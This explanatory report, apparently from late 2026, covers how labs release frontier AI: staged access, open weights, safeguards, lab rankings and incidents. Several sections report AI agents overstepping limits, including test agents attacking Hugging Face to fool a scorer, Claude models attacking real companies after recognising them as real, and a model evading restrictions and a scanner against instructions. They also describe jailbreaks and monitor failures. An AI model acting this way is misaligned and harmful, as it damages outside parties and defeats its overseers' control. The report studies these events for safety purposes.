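# Releasing powerful AI safely: how labs' choices, the number of leading labs and slowdowns affect the risk

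## What does it mean to deploy a powerful AI system, and who are the leading labs?

Deploying an AI system means putting it to real use. The users can be the public, a few chosen customers or, in internal deployment, the staff of the company that built the system. "Labs" are the companies that build the most capable systems. A lab decides when to deploy a system, to whom, and with what safeguards. Safeguards prevent or detect harmful use or behaviour. They include training the system to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring, and checking who the users are.

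The core of such a system is a model, a very large set of numbers (its weights, or trained parameters) that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. By late 2026 the output is often an action. OpenAI, the American lab behind ChatGPT, lists filling out online forms, updating customer records, and installing and testing software among the uses of its model GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a standard test of computer use, the model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task. Such a system can do damage directly, without a person carrying out its advice.

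### From training to open weights

Researchers have divided the life of an AI system into as many as nineteen steps, according to *AI governance challenges part 2*, an article from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. CFG uses three: design, development and deployment. Six steps are enough to follow a release.

A lab first trains the model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights until the outputs improve. It then trains the model further to shape its behaviour. Everything is still reversible at this stage, because the lab can stop the run, train again or delete the result.

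In testing, staff and sometimes outside evaluators measure what the model can do and how it behaves, including whether it has dangerous abilities such as deceiving users to reach a goal. The lab can still decide not to release the model, but a system that can act may do harm during testing that switching it off won't undo. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI paused parts of its development work afterwards.

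Labs often use a model internally well before any customer sees it. Staff have it write code or run experiments, where it can do harm even if it is never released. The lab can stop using the model immediately, but the code it wrote stays wherever staff have installed it. Internal use also means that a lab may have a stronger model than the public has seen. In September 2026, days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that a stronger, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

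The next step is to give access to chosen customers. Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, let partners in its Project Glasswing use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software bugs before the model's public release. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, found in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities that June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing fits the model's arrival but does not prove that the model found the flaws. OpenAI also limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. When a lab has few users and knows them all by name, it can withdraw access quickly and has some idea of what each user did with the model.

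General access opens the system to anyone who signs up or pays. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra this way on 17 November 2026, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Subscribers could use it in ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex, and developers could call it from their own software through an API. The weights stay on servers the lab controls, so the lab can tighten a filter overnight or shut down the service. Access can also end soon after launch. A week after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, placed it at the top of its index but noted that it was "currently unavailable". Users keep anything they obtained before access ended, such as a working piece of malicious code.

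The last step is to release the model with open weights. The lab publishes the weights as a file, and anyone can run the model, alter it or train it to stop refusing requests. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published, so a lab that regrets the decision can only withhold its next model.

Staged release means opening access to a system in steps, with checks between them. A lab can withdraw access at every step except the last, but the effects of the system's actions are permanent from the first one. This makes staged release appealing, because the lab can learn from a small group of users while it can still stop.

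### The kinds of harm

The most familiar risk is misuse by outsiders, who might use the system to write malware, run a scam or plan an attack. According to CFG's article, a lab cannot simply train this danger out because, although some abilities are harmful in themselves, most are general, such as understanding and writing text, and become harmful only through how people use them. Cybersecurity is the clearest example. In testing, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, a skill that is useful both to people who repair flaws and to attackers. Filters help, but users get around them with carefully worded requests, which is called jailbreaking.

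A system can also act against its instructions without a malicious user, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Specialists call the work of making systems do what their developers intend "alignment", and senior people at the labs do not claim to have finished it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. His estimate is a personal judgement rather than a measurement, but it shows what the people closest to the work mean by catastrophe.

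A model can also be stolen or copied. Its weights are stored in a file, and an intruder or disloyal employee who takes that file gets everything an open release would have provided, without the filters and monitoring on the lab's servers. Theft therefore makes any of the earlier steps as irreversible as an open release, at a time the lab doesn't choose. A rival can also copy part of a model's ability without the file, by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them.

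Lastly, many systems acting at once can cause harm even if each does little damage alone. Copies of one model share its faults, so they can all fail in the same way at the same time, and agents that trade or exchange messages can produce results that nobody planned. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described an extreme version in which "self-sovereign" agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Ball presents this as a possibility, and no one has reported such a population in the real world.

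### Who the leading labs are

A leading lab is a company whose best system is at most a few months behind the best in the world. As of late 2026, the leading labs by most measures are three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index in November, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and Artificial Analysis (2026) put OpenAI second after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. Meta, with its Muse models, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with Grok, are close behind.

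The strongest Chinese developers are Moonshot (the Kimi models), Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai (GLM) and DeepSeek, with Tencent, Xiaomi and Baidu behind them. Several of them publish their models' weights, so most of the strongest open models are Chinese. Some American developers, such as Thinking Machines, also publish weights.

How many of these count as leading depends on what "a few months" means. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of about 1.2 points corresponds to one month. The table applies that rate to each lab's best listed score in a single edition of the index, which includes models up to June 2026.

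| Lab | Best model listed | Score | Months behind the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 5.8 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 6.9 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7.3 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 9.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 10.6 |

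There are two leading labs with a cut-off of three months, four with six months, and seven with nine months, three of them Chinese. The scores are also less precise than their decimals suggest. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a range of 158.4 to 170.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a range of 152.5 to 163.0, so the two overlap. Part of Google's gap is due to timing, since its best entry dates from February and OpenAI's from late April.

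Any such count has to use a single version of an index, as of a single date. Epoch re-estimates all its scores whenever new results come in. Claude Opus 4.5 had a score of 149.6 in the June table, but Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.5* listed it at 152 by mid-November. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index from version to version. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on the version introduced in early September and 57 on the next one, in October.

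The gaps between the leading labs also narrow and widen within months. In early June, two labs had a model above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index. By 17 July, after the launches described in Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), six labs did. The top three models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, came from three different labs and were within three points of each other. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that by late October Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's best model was eight points below the leader. Google was competing for the lead again after the November releases.

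This helps explain why informed people describe the field so differently. Stanford University's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), found that the gap between the top models was shrinking and that the gap between American and Chinese models had almost closed. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argued in September that two American companies dominate and that the rest will struggle to catch up. Stanford's finding is based on 2025 and fits July 2026 well enough. Alberto's view fits October, but Google's recovery in November counts against it. Over a longer period, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimate in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that open-weight models from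 any country trailed closed ones by about four months in early 2026.

Even the order of the top labs depends on the test. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that in the last week of November Google held the first three places on Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, and OpenAI had no model in the top ten. Anthropic held the first three places on Arena's separate ranking for web development. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses tasks from 44 occupations. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot finished within ten points of each other on it, with margins of error of about 25 points either way, so there was no clear leader for that kind of work.

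### How long a lead lasts

A lab's lead is the time a rival would need to match its current best system. Leads have become shorter. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, was a little over three months. The top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4, and June 2026, and the median stay was about seven weeks, as The Decoder reported in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

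Suppose a lab has a finished model that would take first place today, and its testers ask for eight more weeks. The frontier rises by about two points in that time, which is less than the step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The lab would lose little ground in capability, but it may miss first place entirely, because a typical leader loses the top place within eight weeks. A lab in GPT-4's position could have spent the same eight weeks on testing and still kept ten months of its lead.

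The seven-week figure probably overstates the competitive pressure on labs somewhat, because it measures how long a model stays on top, and the next top model sometimes comes from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini set the record in September 2024, its o1 took over in December, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook it on 31 March 2025, so OpenAI as a company led for more than six months. First place may also matter less than it seems, since Stanford HAI sees competition moving towards cost, reliability and practical usefulness. Still, newer models overtake older ones quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second of 148 models on Epoch's index at its release in November 2025 and 61st of 240 a year later.

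Whether powerful AI systems are released safely depends on three things. The first is the lab's choices about what to test, whom to give access and which irreversible steps to take. The second is pressure from rivals, which affects how much a lab loses by each extra week of caution and may change with the number of competing labs. The third is the pace of the whole field, which no single lab controls. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of several rival labs voiced support. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had already rejected the idea of a pause, saying "We can't pause" because China would not.

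## Which release choices limit the harm outsiders can do?

Before release, a lab can limit misuse by choosing who gets a model and in what form. After release, it can watch how people use the model and cut off access. Most of these options depend on whether the lab keeps the weights on its own servers.

### Closed or open weights

A lab that keeps its weights closed can screen requests, ban users who try to build malware, and repair its filters. It loses these controls if it publishes the weights. The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which people who have the weights can often undo easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, refused a few of the institute's test tasks, but this hardly slowed the testers. Moonshot's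 Kimi K3 did not refuse when government testers used it to develop exploits (code that turns a software flaw into a break-in) and carry out offensive operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*.

Customers who use a closed-weight model have to send the lab their data, and the lab can change or withdraw the model they rely on. Keeping the weights closed also stops protecting against misuse if someone steals them or a rival publishes an equally capable model, so it delays the spread of a dangerous ability but rarely prevents it.

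### Staged release and vetting

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. In February it published a small version and held back the largest one because OpenAI feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Larger versions followed in May and August. OpenAI published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Each stage released a bigger model with open weights, so OpenAI could halt the rollout between stages but could not withdraw a model it had already released.

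Labs today usually stage a release by group of users. In August 2026 the Chinese lab Z.ai warned that its model GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the lasting one at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Two weeks is enough time for a round of testing and some extra refusal training, but it is short for repairing the software that the model could attack.

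A delay also lets outsiders inform the decision to publish a model's weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Before that date, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated those capabilities significantly below those of the newest closed models. Such testing protects people only if the lab is willing to change its plans after a bad result.

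Vetting users lets a lab trust some of them with riskier functions. Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, approved users still may not steal data, create or spread malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits to teams that find and fix flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

Limiting access to vetted users shuts out honest people who haven't been approved, such as a volunteer who maintains widely used software without a company's backing. Vetting fails when an approved user turns out to be dishonest or loses control of an account, and both become more likely as more users are approved.

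### Filters, monitoring and withheld abilities

A lab can't vet millions of ordinary users in this way, so it limits what the model will do for them. CFG describes two older methods, a system prompt (instructions that the application adds to each request without showing the user) and filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Labs now use several safeguards together. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers as they happen), and look for suspicious patterns in past use.

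Classifiers sometimes miss harmful requests and sometimes block harmless ones, so Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. A user who gets slightly past the filter will usually reach only harmless material, because the filter starts blocking well before requests become dangerous. The most serious failure is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

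Honest users run into a wider margin more often. When one of Claude Fable 5's classifiers was triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said at the June launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But most questions about biology and chemistry went to the older model, so medical researchers lost much of the new model's benefit.

Monitoring is worth adding because people can try repeatedly to get past a model's refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. If monitoring closed the account after three attempts, the chance would fall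 to 23%. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has further filters behind the refusals. The 23% figure also assumes that the person can't open another account, which is why labs need to know something about who their users are.

Labs need records to monitor how their models are used. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It said it would not train models on this data. Even a month of storage is a drawback for customers with secrets to protect.

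Labs can also withhold a particular capability, such as writing exploits, from everyone except approved users. The capability stays in the weights, so anyone who stole them could still use it, but the lab can grant access one area at a time. For example, Anthropic planned to give some biologists a version of Fable 5 without the biology safeguards but with the cyber safeguards.

### Two releases in September 2026

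On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" cyber level, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In one assessment, Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file. OpenAI had already delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

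OpenAI then released the model on 3 September, the date of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public version would help with defensive work, such as reviewing code for security problems, but blocked exploit creation. Only a small group of "alpha testers" received the full cyber functions. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the group included the people who maintain the most exposed software. OpenAI planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

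The refusal rates for Astra come from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI also says that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones, but the company warned users to expect more friction than it ultimately wanted. Both can be true, because the extra checks around the model can interrupt work that the model would have accepted.

Anthropic also released a model on 1 September, under two names. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes the company as saying that the two "are the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Fable 5.1 was available to paying subscribers and developers. Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, was available only to approved users. tbreak reported that at launch these were a set of US organisations. Hospital networks and software companies outside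 the US had to wait for access, even if attackers were just as interested in them.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to the partners in Project Glasswing, and on 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the partners. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that outsiders had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the release. A programme that paid people to find weaknesses produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. One outside partner sent the model harmful cyber requests one at a time, and it complied with none of them. UK AISI, however, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. That result is the most informative because it suggests that a skilled team with more time might have succeeded.

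Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected version 5.1 to bring 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions, which suggests that caution was losing Anthropic business. Fewer interventions could mean that the classifiers had become more accurate, or that Anthropic had accepted a smaller margin of safety. We would also need to know how many harmful requests now get through to tell which.

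### Withdrawal and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic shut off Fable 5 three days after its public release, after receiving an export control directive from the US government on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

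The letter gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic later said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that the work was routine and that weaker models could do it too. It named eight that had produced the same demonstration, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

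Anthropic had lost its best product, so it had a strong incentive to call the problem minor. But its comparison with other models is specific enough for others to check, and if the comparison is right, the suspension took very little away from attackers. Defenders lost much more, because the order also cut off the Glasswing partners' access to Mythos 5.

Access returned in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, by the company's own measurement, but raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, parts of the government disagreed about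 whether the safeguards were adequate.

The episode shows that a lab can withdraw a closed model quickly, but that doing so also cuts off legitimate users. Anthropic objected that a rule of recalling models over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases, because no lab can make a model immune to jailbreaks. It has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, rating each jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A lab could then fix a minor weakness while the model stays in use and save emergency measures for a severe one. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note on the order by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their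 users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic could have kept the service running for Americans, but every user would have had to give up some privacy.

### What a few months of restricted access can buy

Restricting a model protects people until someone publishes an equally capable one with open weights. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were four months behind closed ones in general ability. In July, UK AISI put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The higher figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in the attack as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous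 November. The institute trusts the second comparison less because it uses fewer tests.

Mythos Preview reached its first partners in April 2026. A comparable open model would be on the internet in August if open models lag by four months, or in November if they lag by seven. If a software company with early access spends the first month finding and fixing flaws, its customers would then have three months to install the fixes with the shorter lag and six with the longer one. A hospital that updates its equipment every quarter would only just be in time with three months, while a factory that updates twice a year would need six.

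Defenders can fix many security bugs in a month of concentrated work. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 in April after getting early access to Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. At its old pace of about 30 a month, Mozilla would have fixed some 120 bugs in a four-month window. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the increase partly to much better techniques for directing the models and separating real flaws from noise. An organisation that received the same model without that expertise would probably achieve less.

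The longer estimates of the lag have held up better so far. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. That places GLM-5.3, released in August, level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. Z.ai's own results were more favourable, putting GLM-5.3 ahead of Fable 5 at finding known flaws, though still behind it at developing exploits. The four-month estimate for general ability may also be too short. Epoch AI measured the same gap as eight points on its index and compared it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and argues that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it calls its data imperfect.

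Fixing a flaw creates a danger, because the repair shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built working exploits from eight of them without human help. From 21 fixes to the core of Windows, it produced eight complete attacks. Mythos built one exploit for an already disclosed Windows flaw in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Open models can now do some of this too. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

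Once a flaw has been repaired in public, attackers have until users install the update to exploit it, however far open models trail in general. Software makers can shorten that period by shipping fixes soon after writing them and by installing updates automatically. They can also withhold details of the flaw, as Mozilla ordinarily does for several months after a fix. Organisations that can't update quickly can disconnect old equipment from the internet and watch their networks more closely. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." That is plausible for a browser with a full-time security team, but much less so for a device whose manufacturer has gone out of business.

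### The case for openness

Open weights have benefits that no closed service fully matches. Some safety research needs access to the weights, including some work by UK AISI's Model Transparency team. Labs reply that they can give outsiders access without publishing the weights, as Anthropic did when it let government testers attack Fable 5's safeguards. But the lab then chooses the testers and may be the one that announces the results, whereas researchers who download a model can publish what they find without anyone's permission.

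Defenders also benefit from openness. They can run an open model on their own machines, which keeps confidential code in-house, and no company or government can cut off their access, as happened to the Glasswing partners in June. Open models are often cheaper too. UK AISI paid roughly $85 for a long simulated attack with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and estimated the cost at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. But attackers get the same privacy, reliability and low price. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* argues that open models are only months behind in ability but far behind in safety.

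The third argument is that keeping the strongest models closed lets a few companies, and the governments with authority over them, decide who may use them. In 2026 those decisions favoured American organisations. Publishing weights takes that decision away from them, although running a large model still requires expensive hardware. A wider vetting programme with public criteria and a right of appeal would partly answer this argument while keeping the ability to withdraw access. Anthropic itself asked for something similar after the suspension, when it called for unsafe releases to be blocked through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

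The arguments for publishing a model are strongest when its dangerous abilities are already widespread, since one more such model adds little for attackers. They are weakest for the first model with a new dangerous ability. A lab can keep that model closed for six months while defenders prepare and still publish it afterwards, but it can't undo the decision to publish.

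## Why does a system need safeguards before anyone outside can use it?

A lab often uses a model internally for months before its release, and much of this work requires tools, passwords and access to other computers. The lab also has to test what the model can do, and it usually turns off some safeguards for those tests, because testers learn little about how well a model can carry out attacks if it refuses to try. Some models never leave the lab, so a rule that requires safeguards only at release would never apply to them.

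In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. A month earlier, a model that OpenAI never meant to release had caused the year's best-known AI incident.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a vulnerable program and tells it to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without the internet. Instead, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).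 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days in total.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. The unreleased research model did most of the damage, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

OpenAI could have noticed much sooner. Agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in mid-May, and an internal team saw this, along with forbidden internet access, later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed cyber testing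 on 7 July, when the leaders handling the outage still did not know about the message board.

Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. OpenAI started to investigate its agents after another alert on 19 July, connected them to the attack on 20 July and told the public a day later. By then the attack had been over for a week. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed and others that it failed to act on, such as the alert of 27 June. Better detection alone would therefore not have been enough.

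METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Mistakes in the test had made many of their tasks impossible. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in, but they expected the scorer to reject flags obtained that way. Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to fool the scorer, which led to the attack. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag.

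OpenAI gives more weight to the explanation that the agents were looking for solutions online. Both explanations describe reward hacking, in which a system earns a reward without doing the task as intended, but they suggest different precautions. Keeping the answers secret would help against agents looking for answers to copy, but it would do little against agents trying to understand the scorer, because those agents may attack any computer that could hold a clue. Removing impossible tasks would help in either case. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

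The numbers of agents and messages are more certain than the agents' motives. METR took the messages from the board itself, but it inferred the motives from the agents' written reasoning. It also relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate and had the right to remove non-public information. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

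The models in the test lacked protections that OpenAI gives its customers. OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could cut a model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This claim is less reassuring because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight, and staff had already dismissed one alert in June.

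OpenAI locked down the weights of the research model and related models by 23 July and stopped all training and use of the research model two days later. It now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI has also isolated risky work more strictly and paused some training.

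### The incidents Anthropic found

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In each case, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

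Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database that held several hundred rows of real data. It continued after recognising the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran during the hour or so it was online. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

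Anthropic first called these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement on 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original record with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model admitted more often that it might cause harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

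The reruns also weaken the most hopeful part of the July account, the research model's decision to stop. The model kept attacking in most reruns, so that decision may have been luck. A simulated test based on the Mythos 5 incident gives better evidence of progress. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. That is a large improvement, but 30% is still far too high for a system with a real internet connection.

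The September assessment also added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and went unnoticed for about seven months. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, had criticised Anthropic for taking three months to find an incident from April. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

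Anthropic's audits before release had found no sign of such severe misbehaviour. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the surroundings as simulated. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. This suggests that a lab should monitor a model's actions as well as its reasoning.

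Anthropic paused cyber tests by outside partners and later resumed them under stricter conditions. Partners must now check that the test is sealed off and the task can be solved, and tell the model which systems it may access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends instructing a model not to use the internet instead of telling it that it has no access. The instruction still applies if someone has left the connection open.

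### A model that OpenAI withdrew from its own staff

Ordinary work can cause trouble too. On 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about a model that can work on one problem for very long periods. OpenAI had let a limited group of staff use the model under monitoring.

In one internal test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, a workplace messaging service. The task's public instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The model spent an hour getting around a restriction, then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they reached the restriction. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions and deliberately worked around a scanner that had blocked it.

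OpenAI's tests before deployment hadn't revealed these behaviours, so it paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions. It added a monitor that follows the whole task, because a step such as opening a file may look harmless on its own. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, several weeks before publishing its account.

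This pause worked better than the response to the Hugging Face warnings because OpenAI treated the model's internal use as a deployment. It limited the number of users, watched for unwanted behaviour and withdrew the model when problems appeared. The cyber tests involved tens of thousands of agents without the same monitoring.

### What a lab can decide before release

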